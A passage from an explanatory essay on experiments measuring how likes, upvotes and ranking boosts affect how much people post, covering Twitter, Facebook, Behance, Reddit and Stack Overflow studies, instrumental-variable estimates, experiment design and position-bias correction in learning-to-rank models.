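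Posts closer to the norm also scored slightly higher. In the regression, a 0.1 rise in similarity was associated with a rise of about 3% in one plus the score. The association disappeared when Li, Han and colleagues shuffled the scores, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. We can't tell from this test whether readers preferred these posts or saw them more often, and the researchers do not claim that scores affected what agents did next. Upvotes might affect how much some agents post by keeping them active, but an owner could also leave an agent running for other reasons.

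None of these studies randomised votes or recorded views. Moltbook's public data include vote totals but not who voted, and Li, Han and Zhang report that there is no feasible way to log which posts an agent has seen. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* used agents run by its own researchers. Researchers who do this could at least record whether an agent had read its score before writing its next post.

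## Experiments that randomise exposure

A platform can choose whose posts readers see, but it can't make readers like them. In a boost experiment, the platform picks some authors at random and raises the ranking scores of everything they post. More readers see these posts and some react, so the authors receive more engagement than they otherwise would. Because the choice is random, neither talent nor news events can explain why boosted authors later behave differently from other authors.

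Statisticians call this an encouragement design, because the experimenter makes the treatment more likely without assigning it directly. Mummalaneni and colleagues considered randomising engagement itself but ruled it out, because Twitter would have had to invent likes.

### Multiplying scores by 16

Their experiment ran on Twitter from 2 to 17 September 2021 and included 4.87 million users. Each user entered the experiment with their first tweet in that period. Twitter put a third of the users in the boosted group and multiplied the scores of all that group's tweets by 16 until the period ended. The researchers then measured what all the users did over the next two weeks, when the boost was off.

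With the boost, a tweet that a reader had a 1% chance of engaging with ranked as if the chance were 16%, ahead of an unboosted tweet with a 15% chance. The factor of 16 was a compromise, since a much smaller one would hardly have changed the feeds and a much larger one would have filled them with tweets readers didn't want. Mummalaneni and colleagues give the example of a tweet that rises from rank 300 to rank 100.

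| Average per user | Control | Boosted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements received during the boost | 268.5 | 724.2 | 455.6 |
| Minutes on Twitter in the next two weeks | 589.5 | 595.4 | 6.0 |
| Tweets written in the next two weeks | 38.3 | 38.9 | 0.7 |
| Likes given to others in the next two weeks | 145.3 | 147.8 | 2.4 |

Engagements (likes, retweets and replies combined) rose by 170%, while time on Twitter rose by 1% and tweets by 1.7%. The effect on time is well established, with a 95% interval of about 4.3 to 7.6 minutes, and the two groups had differed by less than a minute before the experiment. The effect on tweets is less certain, since its interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.2 tweets.

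The extra engagement was spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. The median user received 8 engagements in both groups, and even at the 75th percentile the difference was small, 46 against 40. Nearly all of the increase must therefore have come in the top quarter, where boosted users averaged about 1,800 more engagements than control users. The boost seems to have done almost nothing for a typical author. Someone with few followers appears in few feeds, and a rise from rank 300 to rank 100 makes no difference to readers who stop after 50 tweets.

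### Less than a second per engagement

The six minutes are the effect of the boost as a whole. To estimate the effect of one engagement, Mummalaneni and colleagues used the boost as an instrument, which here means dividing its effect on time by its effect on engagement:

5.976 ÷ 455.642 = 0.0131 minutes.

That is about 0.8 seconds on Twitter over two weeks. The same calculation for posting gives 0.0015 more tweets, or about one more tweet per 690 engagements.

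This estimate gives most weight to the users whose engagement rose most. Syrgkanis, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Instruments*, show that with enough data it approaches

E[θ(X)β(X)] ÷ E[β(X)],

where θ(X) is the response per engagement of users with characteristics X, and β(X) measures how far the instrument moved their engagement.

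Suppose that of 100 boosted authors, 99 gain 5 engagements each and one star gains 45,100. The ordinary authors spend 0.14 minutes longer on Twitter for each extra engagement, and the star 0.012 minutes. The average author then gains 456 engagements and spends 6.1 minutes longer on the site, close to the real figures. Dividing the minutes by the engagements gives 0.013 minutes per engagement, but the average of the 100 individual rates is 0.14, more than ten times as high. The star received 99% of the extra engagements, so it gets 99% of the weight in the 0.013 figure but only 1% in the 0.14 figure.

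Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimated the second kind of average, with a method that Syrgkanis and colleagues had used at TripAdvisor to study the effect of membership on people's use of the site. It starts from a rough estimate θ̂(X) of each user's response and corrects it to

θ̂(X) + (Ỹ − θ̂(X)T̃)Z̃ ÷ β̂(X).

Here Ỹ, T̃ and Z̃ are the user's later activity, engagement and group assignment, each minus the value predicted from the user's characteristics. The bracket contains the activity that the rough estimate does not explain. Dividing by β̂(X) keeps stars from dominating the average. A final model then relates the corrected values to users' characteristics.

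By this method, one engagement adds an average of 0.14 minutes, or 8.4 seconds. The estimates vary widely between users. The median is 0.11 minutes, a quarter of users have an estimate below −0.16, and the top 1% average 2.36. Users in the top 1% tend to have older accounts and to use Twitter on fewer days.

The 8.4-second figure depends much more on the model than the 0.8-second figure does. If the boost brought a group of users only one extra engagement each, and by chance they spent a minute longer on Twitter, dividing the extra time by that small gain would give a response of one minute per engagement. There must be many groups like this, since the typical user gained so little.

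One of the published coefficients looks like an error of this kind. Being in Mexico adds 1.94 minutes per engagement, compared with 0.10 for Brazil and −0.09 for Argentina. There is no obvious reason why Mexicans would respond so differently. About 3% of the users were in Mexico, so this coefficient accounts for 0.056 minutes, or 40%, of the 0.14-minute average.

Multiplying the 8.4 seconds by the 456 extra engagements overstates the effect of the boost, giving 64 minutes when the actual effect was six. The higher rate of 8.4 seconds per engagement describes ordinary authors, who received few of the extra engagements. Even at that rate, the median user's 8 engagements would add only about a minute over two weeks, compared with the 291 minutes they had spent on Twitter in the two weeks before the experiment.

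### Other ways a boost can affect authors

These estimates all rely on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the boost changed authors' later activity only through the engagement they received. That assumption is more plausible for Twitter in 2021 than it would be now. Mummalaneni and colleagues say that authors could not see which group they were in or how often Twitter had shown their tweets, and Twitter did not add public view counts until late 2022.

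But a boost can also bring followers, who may encourage an author to keep posting and who go on reading and liking after the boost has ended. Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, report a spring 2022 experiment on a short-video platform in Asia with 960,401 creators who had fewer than 1,000 followers. The platform raised the ranking of about half of them for two weeks. Their videos got 266% more exposure than those of the control group, and the creators gained 290% more new followers.

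If new followers make authors more active, dividing by engagement gives too high a figure, as dividing by likes did in the earlier example of an added like. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no systematic evidence that extra followers had biased their result, but say they can't completely rule it out without a second instrument, such as another group in the experiment. If Twitter had boosted a third group only among people who already followed them, those authors would have gained engagement but few new followers, and comparing the two boosts could have separated the effects. The boost could also have affected authors' activity through direct messages, which the researchers had no data on but thought too rare to matter much.

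The ranking may also have continued to favour boosted authors after the boost ended. Mummalaneni and colleagues say that a tweet's score typically depends partly on its author's earlier popularity. Two weeks of extra likes could therefore have improved an author's rank in the next two weeks, when the researchers were measuring activity. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a related problem on a video platform, where engagement from users in the treatment group can raise a video's score and so its rank for everyone else. If boosted authors did keep a higher rank on Twitter, part of the six minutes was a response to likes that arrived after the boost. The calculation divides only by engagement received during the boost, so it would overstate the effect of each engagement.

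The likes also came from readers who would not otherwise have seen the tweet. Authors may care more about a like from a friend than one from a stranger, in which case the estimate would understate the effect of the likes they usually get.

### Why boosting everyone boosts no one

A boost raises tweet scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 to 0.32, 0.48 and 0.80 without changing their order. If Twitter had boosted every author, no tweet would have changed position and nobody would have gained engagement. The six minutes are the effect of being boosted when few others are, and that effect shrinks as the platform boosts more authors.

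Boosted tweets also push other tweets down, which is the interference that Zhan and colleagues found on Weixin Channels. Mummalaneni and colleagues think this mattered little on Twitter because the boosted group was only about 0.8% of active users. If readers' total engagement was fixed and the loss was spread across all other active users, each would have lost about 3.6 engagements on average, which is small compared with the control group's 268.5. The loss would be larger if many active users did not tweet. If only a quarter of them tweeted in those two weeks, the boosted group would have been 3.2% of those who tweeted, and the others would have lost about 15 engagements each.

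Mummalaneni and colleagues also argue that interference would not invalidate their per-engagement estimate, because any likes the boost took from control users are already counted in the difference of 456. The argument is good if losing an engagement reduces activity by about as much as gaining one increases it. It doesn't apply to the six minutes, which would still include the effect of the control users' losses.

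Experimenters have designs that are meant to predict what a ranking change would do if everyone received it. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*, describe one that they used at LinkedIn. In its fullest version, it works as follows:

1. Rank all the items with the old system, and again with the new one.
2. Give each item its position from the old ranking if its producer is in the control group, or from the new ranking if its producer is in the treatment group.
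3. Sort the items by these positions and break ties at random.

Each producer then gets roughly the rank they would have if the platform used their system for everybody. If researchers tested Twitter's boost this way, the ranking would stay the same, because every score would be multiplied by 16. They would correctly predict that a universal boost has no effect, but they would learn nothing about how authors respond to likes, because a boost works as an instrument only if it gives some authors an advantage over others.

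Even these designs can be biased when likes influence later rankings. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) proves that a similar design is unbiased if the system has no feedback loops, a condition that visibility-driven amplification violates.

A platform could instead boost only the authors who respond most to engagement. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that one extra engagement for each of the 48,716 users in the top 1% would add 114,894 minutes on Twitter, compared with 29,605 if the platform chose the most active 1%. They warn that the extra engagements may come at the expense of other authors. But they estimate that an extra engagement adds an average of only 0.12 minutes for each of the remaining 99%, so taking one engagement from each of 48,716 of them would lose only about 5,800 minutes.

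A bigger problem is that the researchers choose the users with the highest estimates, then use the same estimates to calculate the benefit. If all users responded equally and the estimates differed only by chance, the top 1% would still look like the best group to boost. Mummalaneni and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the estimates carry over into their calculated totals. Twitter would have to boost the chosen users in a new experiment to measure the actual benefit.

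### A smaller boost on Facebook

Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, report an experiment in which Facebook chose 2% of producers at random and showed their posts to more of their existing followers, but not to anyone else. Compared with another random 2%, these producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, and posted 0.19% more. The paper does not give a margin of error for the 0.19%.

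Growth in followers is a less likely explanation on Facebook than on Twitter, because the Facebook boost did not directly show posts to new people. However, the Facebook result is harder to interpret because its figures appear to come from the period of the boost itself, while the Twitter researchers measured activity after the boost had ended.

The three experiments are easier to compare if posting is divided by the size of the boost.

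| Experiment | What the boost increased | Increase in posting | Increase in posting per 100% boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (Mummalaneni and colleagues) | Engagement, by 170% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Facebook (Lada and colleagues) | Likes, by 26% | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| Short-video platform (Hu and colleagues) | Exposure, by 266% | 5.87% | 2.2% |

The comparison is rough, because the last column assumes that a boost twice as large has twice the effect, and the Twitter average depends heavily on a few popular authors. Still, the Facebook and Twitter results are close. Doubling an author's likes seems to raise posting by about 1%, at least over a few weeks. The response on the video platform may be larger because creators gained many new followers, or because small creators are less used to attention.

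Lada and colleagues also looked for producers who respond more than others to the boost. They trained one model to predict posting with the boost and another to predict posting without it, then trained a third on the difference between the two predictions. When they split producers by the third model's most important feature, posting rose by 1.5% (±1.1) in one group and by 0.11% (±0.17) in the other. Most of the average effect may therefore come from a minority of producers, as the Twitter study also suggests.

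Facebook then used such models in its ranking to give more exposure to producers who were likely to post more in return. This creates a new source of bias for studies that use ordinary feed records. If the platform shows responsive producers to more people, those producers will have both more likes and more posts, even in a week when the likes have no effect on them. Lada and colleagues recommend giving a small random group of producers the average score so that the company can keep measuring responses without this bias.

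### More posts or different posts

A boost raises the scores of all an author's posts, so it gives the author little reason to write one kind instead of another. The Twitter and Facebook studies counted posts and did not examine their content.

Hu and colleagues measured changes in quality by likes, comments and shares per view. Boosted creators did not differ significantly from the others in likes or comments per view, and the 3% rise in shares was only marginally significant. Hu and colleagues conclude that creators made more videos without making worse ones. But the boost also changed who was watching. If new viewers are harder to please than a creator's usual audience, the same rate of likes could mean that the videos had improved.

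The comparison also includes only the 182,753 creators who posted at least one video during the experiment. Since the boost made people post more, it may have kept in some creators who would otherwise have posted nothing. A creator could also switch from cooking to politics without any change in likes per view.

Boosted creators also replied 37% more often to comments on their videos. They may have become keener to talk to their viewers, or they may have had more comments to answer. Mummalaneni and colleagues' measure of engagement is similarly ambiguous, because an angry reply counts as much as a like. Twitter saw no value in separating the two, so this experiment can't show whether authors were responding to praise or to arguments.

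Even if every engagement had been a like, authors could have taken the likes as approval of what they wrote or as a sign that more people were reading. Either interpretation would satisfy the exclusion restriction, since the boost would still work through engagement. The estimate therefore measures how authors respond to the likes that exposure brings, whatever they take those likes to mean.

A platform could test whether likes change what people write by boosting only one kind of post for each author. It might boost the jokes of some randomly chosen authors and the explanations of others, then compare how many jokes the two groups write afterwards. Audience growth would affect both groups, so a difference in their mix of posts would be good evidence that authors had noticed which kind did well. They would still have learned something false about their readers, since the boosted posts did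 well only because the platform showed them to more people.

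## Experiments that change the feedback itself

A researcher can also directly give authors an upvote, a comment or an award, instead of moving their posts up the ranking and waiting for likes. If the ranking ignored this approval, any change in what authors did next would be a direct effect of the reward. But most kinds of approval also bring readers, so the results depend on how much exposure came with the reward.

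### Approval that brings an audience

Adobe owns Behance, a network where artists and designers post their work in albums called projects. Behance staff choose about 50 projects a day to feature. Huang and Narayanan (2020), in *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, randomised when projects were featured. They started with 8,921 projects that the staff had already approved and drew one project from each of 329 users for Behance to feature in August or September 2015. Another 329 users had to wait until late October or later.

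Huang and Narayanan measured attention by views and recognition by "appreciations", Behance's version of likes. Featuring a project increased both, because Behance puts the project on its front page, notifies the owner's followers and adds a permanent badge.

| Week after featuring | Views received | Appreciations received | Change in projects published per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +43% | +66% | +0.020 |
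| 2 | +31% | +22% | +0.001 |
| 3 | +31% | +31% | +0.005 |
| 4 | +25% | +28% | −0.001 |

Before the experiment, these users published about 0.021 projects a day, so being featured roughly doubled their output for a week, adding one project for every seven users. They may have released finished work while they had an audience, but they published no less in the following weeks. They also spent about 28% more time in Adobe's design software in the first week, which suggests new work, although this figure comes from only 138 users and is not significant at the 5% level.

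To find out why people published more, Huang and Narayanan controlled for the change in views, and then separately for the change in appreciations. Featuring no longer had a significant effect of its own in either case. They conclude that the response from other users explains the whole increase and Behance's endorsement explains none of it. Because views and appreciations rose together (a correlation of 0.83), the experiment could not separate the effect of attention from that of recognition. Huang and Narayanan say that views and appreciations should arguably count as one thing.

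Their conclusion about the endorsement is doubtful too. They counted views of all of a user's projects in the same week as they counted new projects. Publishing more raises views and appreciations, because each new project attracts its own. Controlling for views would therefore hide some of the effect of featuring, even if people had published more only because Behance had honoured their work.

Views were still 31% higher in the second week, when publishing had returned to normal, so a larger audience was not enough to keep people publishing more. Huang and Narayanan suggest that users got used to the attention. Alternatively, the news of being featured, which comes only once, may have prompted the extra publishing.

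YouTube combines approval and exposure in a similar way. A video's creator can put a heart beside a viewer's comment, which shows approval and by design makes the comment more likely to appear near the top. Choi, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Creator Hearts*, paired 11,196 hearted comments with comments of similar age, rank, likes and replies on channels of similar size. On channels with 100,000 to a million subscribers, the hearted comment ended up higher on the page in 48% of pairs and lower in 41%. It had more likes in 42% of pairs and fewer in 17%.

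Creators chose which comments to heart, not at random, and the matching ignored what the comments said, so viewers might have liked the hearted comments anyway. The reply counts also suggest this. Extra exposure should bring more replies as well as more likes, but the hearted comment had fewer replies in 12% of pairs and more in only 6%. Either the heart changed how readers responded, or creators tended to choose comments that invite agreement rather than discussion.

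Choi and colleagues did not follow the people who wrote the comments, so their study cannot show whether a heart leads someone to comment more. They point out that people might value a heart for the visibility or for the creator's approval. If visibility matters more, similar marks should work on many platforms, but if the creator's approval matters more, such marks should work less well on Reddit, where members often don't know the moderators.

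### After a popular post

Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, used data on two billion Reddit posts to study what people do after a post goes viral, defined as reaching the top fifth by upvotes, which takes only 21. In the month after their first viral post, people posted 183% more often, going from about one post a month to three. The increase among 9,000 TikTok creators was 190%.

Upvotes also changed exposure, since they move a post up most of Reddit's lists. The increase in posting was about the same after 21 to 26 upvotes as after more than 531. The most popular posts must have reached far more people, so audience size seems to have made little difference beyond a fairly low level. The number of upvotes made little difference either, so this comparison does not show whether people were responding to the upvotes or to the audience.

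Some of the increase may come from measuring it around each person's first viral post. Suppose someone opens an account, posts every three days and has a 20% chance of going viral each time. On average, this person will write about 3.6 posts in the month before the first viral one and ten in the month after, a rise of 180% with no change in how often they post. The comparison group does not remove the problem, because Srinivasan chose a random non-viral post for each of its members, and a random post tends to come later in a person's history than a first viral post.

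If this were the whole explanation, posting would have climbed steadily in the weeks before the viral post. Srinivasan found that it stayed flat except for a small rise in the last two days, so people probably did post more in response to their success, though perhaps by less than 183%.

*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) analysed 11 million Reddit posts and matched highly upvoted ones with similar posts from the same communities that had done less well. Users whose posts were highly upvoted then posted only 2% more often than the comparison users, but their later posts scored 57% higher. By contrast, Srinivasan's Reddit study found much more posting and no significant change in scores.

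The studies define success differently, and Lambert and colleagues looked at later behaviour within the same community, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap between 2% and 183%. The choice of comparison group probably matters a lot. The 57% is also hard to interpret because the later posts may have had more views.

### Adding comments to new posts

Srinivasan also ran an experiment that randomly assigned attention. A program monitored a dozen Reddit communities, including ones for cat pictures and two-sentence horror stories, and picked 2% of the people who posted there. Half received three comments on their post and half received six. A language model wrote short, positive comments, and the program posted them from more than a thousand accounts that looked like ordinary users. With about 90,000 people in the study, each treated group would have had roughly 900.

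People who received three comments wrote about 15% more posts over the next week than those who received none. Six comments had no effect.

The added comments probably did not change the posts' ranking much. According to Srinivasan, Reddit's standard lists use votes and the time of posting, so a comment does not directly change a post's rank. It could do so indirectly if readers notice a discussion, open the post and upvote it. Reddit also has personalised feeds, which may use comments in ways that outsiders can't see. Comparing the final scores of posts with and without added comments would have tested this, but Srinivasan measures only later posts by the same users.

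The original plan also included adding upvotes, but Reddit's defences against vote manipulation made this impossible. Upvotes would have been a worse test of the message because they raise a post's rank directly.

Srinivasan suggests that six comments failed because they looked suspicious. Readers downvoted them more often than the comments in the other group, and were 61% more likely to call them bots. When Srinivasan divided the posts by how often readers had downvoted the added comments, authors whose comments were well received posted more, and those whose comments were badly received posted less. But the downvotes came after the treatment and may partly reflect the community, since hostile readers could both downvote the comments and discourage the author. Montgomery and colleagues found the same problem in many political science experiments. The comparison also doesn't rule out the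 simpler possibility that the effect of three comments was partly luck.

### One anonymous upvote

The experiment that comes closest to holding exposure fixed took place on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each day, Jiang (2024), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, identified people who had posted an answer three days earlier, excluding answers that had been deleted or had a negative score. A random half of these people received one anonymous upvote from an account Jiang controlled. The upvote raised the answer's score by one and the recipient's public reputation by 10 points.

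The study ran from August 2023 to January 2024 and included 12,182 people. Within 21 days, 30.5% of those who received the upvote had written another answer, compared with 26.1% of the others. The gap lasted for at least four months, so the upvote did more than bring forward answers that people would have written anyway. Stack Overflow sends no email about upvotes, and those who received one were no more likely to log in, so the upvote was not just a reminder to visit the site.

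The average number of answers rose by 0.16 from 1.03, or about 16%. Jiang also reports 6%, apparently from reading a coefficient on a transformed scale as a percentage.

An increase of 0.16 answers per upvote is about a hundred times the response per engagement in the Twitter boost. The median person in Jiang's study had written only four answers, with an average score of about half a point, so one upvote was a large part of the approval they had received. On Twitter, most of the extra engagement went to people who already had plenty of it.

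Jiang argues that the upvote could hardly have affected exposure, since Stack Overflow lists questions by their latest activity and an upvote does not count as activity. However, Stack Overflow belongs to the family of sites Dev and colleagues studied, which sort answers by score, so one upvote can lift an answer above another. The effect is probably small, because the upvote came three days after the answer, when the asker had probably already read the replies. Repeating the analysis for questions with only one answer, where the order can't change, would settle whether reordering affected the results.

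### Recognition or privileges

Even with exposure fixed, an upvote on Stack Overflow both expresses approval and adds reputation points, which unlock privileges such as voting on other people's answers at 15 points and commenting anywhere at 50. Jiang calls the desire for recognition a social motive and the desire for privileges an instrumental one.

The thresholds help separate them. Someone with 70 points who receives the upvote moves to 80, passing the threshold at 75, and needs 20 more points to reach the next one at 100. Someone with 87 points moves to 97 and needs only three more. If people answered questions only to earn privileges, the upvote should discourage the first person and encourage the second.

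| Points needed for the next privilege, before the upvote | Increase in the share who answered again |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4.0 percentage points |
| 11–20 | 5.5 percentage points |
| More than 20 | 4.4 percentage points |

The upvote encouraged all three groups, and the differences between them are not significant, so pursuing the next privilege cannot be the main motive. But people in the first group gained a privilege, which might have made answering easier. Jiang checked this by looking at three thresholds whose privileges have nothing to do with answering, such as offering points as a bounty on a question. The upvote had a clear effect on people just below those thresholds too.

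To estimate how much each motive matters, Jiang uses a model in which a person's satisfaction is

U = γR + φq(R),

where R is reputation, q(R) is the number of privileges it has unlocked, and γ and φ are the values the person places on each. People decide whether to write another answer partly by estimating how many upvotes it will get. After n answers, one extra upvote raises that estimate by

θ ÷ (nθ + 1),

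where θ is larger for people who were less certain at the start. With θ = 0.5, the upvote raises the estimate by 0.25 after two answers but only by about 0.05 after 20. The same upvote tells a newcomer more about how readers will receive the next answer.

The results only partly fit this rule. The upvote had less effect on people with more than ten past answers than on those with five to ten (3.8 percentage points compared with 6.3), as the rule predicts. But it had the least effect, 2.5 points, on people with only one or two answers, who should have learned the most. Jiang's model allows for this by letting people differ in how much they value reputation and privileges.

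In simulations with this model, the number of contributors falls to 26% of its normal level when the social motive is removed, but only to 84% when the instrumental motive is removed. These figures are much less certain than the experimental results. The 95% interval for the average of ln φ runs from about −39 to 0, which covers almost any value people might place on privileges. The simulations also remove a motive entirely, whereas the experiment added only ten points.

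The social motive in the model includes everything people value in reputation except privileges. That could include the belief that more people are reading, as it could in the meme experiment by Lindström and colleagues.

### Prompting friends to respond

A platform can produce genuine feedback by prompting users to give it. Srinivasan describes a Facebook experiment by Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in which a design change encouraged users to leave more likes and comments. A 10% increase in the feedback people received led them to create 0.7% more posts. In this method, called a peer encouragement design, experimenters influence an author's friends and then observe how the author responds.

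At that rate, doubling the feedback would raise posting by about 7%, compared with about 1% in the ranking boosts on Facebook and Twitter. A boost brings more readers who react at roughly the usual rate, while encouragement makes existing readers react more. The larger effect may mean that authors care more about how readers respond than about how many there are. But the comparison extrapolates from a 10% change in feedback to a 100% change, and exposure may also have changed. If Facebook's ranking took account of friends' likes then, as it does now, the extra feedback would also have brought more readers.

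### Crossing the message with the ranking

A platform could separate the two routes without adding any likes by varying when authors see the likes they receive and whether the ranking counts them. Some randomly chosen authors would see their likes at once, while others would see them only when the experiment ended. Within each group, the ranking would count likes for a random half of the authors and rank the other half's posts by predictions made before any reader had reacted. The platform would then compare how much the four groups wrote in the following week.

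Suppose a post gets 10 likes if the ranking ignores them. If the ranking counts them, the post gets 40 more views and four more likes. Authors who see no likes and get no extra views write three posts. As in the earlier example of an added like, each like an author sees adds 0.02 posts, and the followers and replies that come with 40 extra views add another 0.03.

| Posts written in the following week | Ranking ignores likes | Ranking counts likes | Difference |
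|---|---|---|---|
| Author sees likes at once | 3.20 | 3.31 | 0.11 |
| Author sees likes later | 3.00 | 3.03 | 0.03 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The direct effect is 0.20 (first column), and the exposure-mediated effect is 0.11 (top row). The effect of exposure falls to 0.03 when authors can't see the likes it brings.

The interaction is the difference between these two exposure effects, 0.08. It comes from the four extra likes, which occur only because of the ranking and which the author sees only through the notification. In a real system, the interaction could be smaller if authors overlook extra likes on popular posts.

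The platform would have to hide public like counts in all four groups. Otherwise authors could see the delayed likes on their own posts, and readers would respond to the counts. The platform would also need to check that, when the ranking ignored likes, authors who saw their likes got no more views than those who didn't. If they did get more, the 0.20 would include some of the effect of exposure.

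The earlier test with jokes and explanations could use delayed likes instead of a boost. Likes would not affect the ranking. Some authors would see likes on their jokes immediately and likes on their explanations later, while others would see the reverse. If the first group then wrote more jokes than the second, exposure would be an unlikely cause.

### The cost in users and in honesty

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups at the 5% level, an experimenter needs about 15.7σ²/δ² people in each, where σ is the standard deviation of the number of posts. An interaction involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the requirement to 31.4σ²/δ² per group. If σ is five posts a week, the numbers are:

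| Effect | Size | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing likes, when the ranking ignores them | 0.20 | 9,800 |
| Exposure, when authors see their likes | 0.11 | 32,000 |
| Interaction | 0.08 | 123,000 |
| Exposure, when authors see their likes later | 0.03 | 436,000 |

Measuring the interaction would therefore take about 490,000 people across the four groups. If past and later posting have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for how much each person had posted before would cut every figure in the table by 64%. But some people post far more than others on real platforms, so σ may be much larger than five. Even the Twitter boost, with its millions of users, left a wide margin of error for the number of tweets.

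Only a large platform could run such an experiment, and it would have to keep the four groups a small part of the whole to limit interference between posts.

Experiments that add feedback tend to mislead the people who receive it. In Srinivasan's experiment, authors had every reason to think that people had written the comments. Jiang's upvotes went to randomly chosen answers, so authors who took one as a sign that another reader had found their answer helpful were somewhat misled. Jiang says that the experiment involved no deception, and the upvotes did come from a real person and went only to answers that other users had not marked down. Huang and Narayanan changed only the timing of honours that Behance meant to give anyway, which seems the most honest of the three approaches.

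Delaying likes is closer to the Behance approach, because every like is real and eventually arrives. But authors who see no likes for a week may conclude that nobody enjoyed their post. This is unkind, and it would make the effect of seeing likes look too large, because the delayed group would be reacting to apparent disapproval instead of to a lack of information.

The platform could tell authors that likes on their posts will appear later, though some might then wait for them before posting again. It should also tell readers that their likes won't help posts spread in two of the groups, since people sometimes like a post for that reason. Asking everyone for consent would be even more honest, but the people who agree to delayed likes may be those who care least about likes.

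## Ranking models that learn from clicks

An engineer who trains a ranking model on raw clicks makes the same mistake as an author who compares raw likes, and the model then decides what readers see next. Unbiased learning to rank is the field that tries to correct this. Most of its methods apply views times appeal to a single showing:

P(click on item d at position k) = e_k × r_d.

Here e_k, called examination, is the probability that a reader looks at position k, and r_d is the item's relevance, or appeal.

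Suppose a search page always shows item A first and item B second, and readers click A 20% of the time and B 10%. If every reader looks at the first position and half look at the second, B's relevance is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, the same as A's. A model trained on raw clicks would learn that A is twice as relevant.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Since only half of the readers look at B, each click on it should count double. Inverse propensity weighting applies this rule to every click. The propensity is the examination probability, and the estimate from N showings of an item is

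r̂_d = (1/N) Σ c_i ÷ e_k(i),

where c_i is 1 if the reader clicked at showing i and 0 otherwise, and k(i) is the item's position at the time.

This estimate is unbiased. At position k, the expected value of c_i is e_k r_d, so the expected value of c_i ÷ e_k is r_d. This holds at every position, so the average over all showings also has the expected value r_d.

The proof requires the examination probabilities to be correct and nonzero. It also requires an item's relevance to be the same wherever it appears. This second condition fails if the platform places an item higher for readers who are more interested in it, unless the model has the information the platform used to distinguish those readers.

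An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. A click at a position that only 5% of readers look at counts as 20 clicks. The variance of one weighted showing is r ÷ e − r², where r is the item's relevance and e is the share of readers who look at its position. For an item with a relevance of 0.2, the variance is 0.16 at a position everyone looks at and 3.96 at the 5% position. The 5% position therefore needs about 25 times as many showings for the same precision.

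Engineers often set a minimum propensity, such as 0.1, which is called clipping. This makes the estimates steadier but too low. With a minimum of 0.1, each click at the 5% position would count as 10 instead of 20, so the item would seem half as relevant as it is.

*Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2023) compares weighting by examination with a more general method that divides by the probability of the whole ranking. The general method requires the logging policy to show every order that a new ranker might choose, and ten items have 3.6 million possible orders. Weighting by examination works even if the logging policy always shows the same order, but only because it assumes a particular model of how people click.

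That model may be wrong, since readers may click a top result just because they trust the search engine. Oosterhuis allows for this by writing the click probability as α_k r_d + β_k, where β_k is the rate at which readers click irrelevant items at position k. In his simulations, which use values based on earlier measurements, this rate is 65% at the top position and 8% at the fifth. Subtracting β_k from each c_i before weighting it corrects for these clicks. Feeds may need this correction less than search engines, since Chan and colleagues found no sign that rank changed how people judged Reddit posts.

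### Doubly robust estimation

Inverse propensity weighting gives an item that nobody has clicked a relevance of zero, even if the platform never showed it. A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction of relevance, r̃, and uses clicks to correct it. Without the trust term, the version Oosterhuis developed for rankings is

r̃ + Σ (c_i − e_k(i) r̃) ÷ (Nρ),

where ρ is the item's average examination probability, or the clipping minimum if that is higher. The sum is the number of clicks the item received minus the number the model predicted.

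Suppose the platform shows an item with a relevance of 0.2 at the 5% position 1,000 times, and it gets 10 clicks. With clipping at 0.1, inverse propensity weighting gives 10 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.10. If the model predicts a relevance of 0.18, it expects nine clicks, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.18 + (10 − 9) ÷ 100 = 0.19. The prediction restores 0.09 of the 0.10 that clipping removed. With a fixed position and no clipping, the prediction cancels out and the two methods give the same answer.

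The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if, for each item, either the propensity is correct and unclipped or the prediction is correct. Oosterhuis also proves that it has no more bias or variance than inverse propensity weighting if every prediction lies between zero and twice the true relevance. Both results depend on correct examination probabilities.

He tested the method with simulated clicks on three public search datasets. When the page showed only five results, the doubly robust method needed fewer than a million logged rankings to match the performance of inverse propensity weighting with a billion. But the simulated readers behaved exactly as the method assumes, so its advantage could be much smaller with real readers.

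### Learning position and relevance together

A two-tower model estimates examination and relevance from the same clicks. It has one neural network, or tower, that predicts an item's relevance from its features and another that predicts the effect of its position. The usual version adds their outputs:

log-odds of a click = θ_k + γ_d.

When clicks are rare, this is nearly the same as multiplying examination by relevance. After training, engineers discard the position tower and rank items by γ_d alone. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) lists Airbnb, Yandex and YouTube among the companies that have used such models.

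This approach fails for items A and B. If the examination probability of the first position is fixed at 1, A's relevance is 0.2. B's 10% click rate fits equally well with a relevance of 0.2 if half of the readers look at the second position, 0.1 if all of them look, or 0.4 if a quarter look. These clicks therefore can't determine which item should come first, and more clicks on the same page would not help.

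The platform can work out B's relevance without ever showing B first, by showing A in the second position. If readers then click A 10% of the time, examination there is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, and B's relevance must be 0.2.

### Linking positions by swapping items

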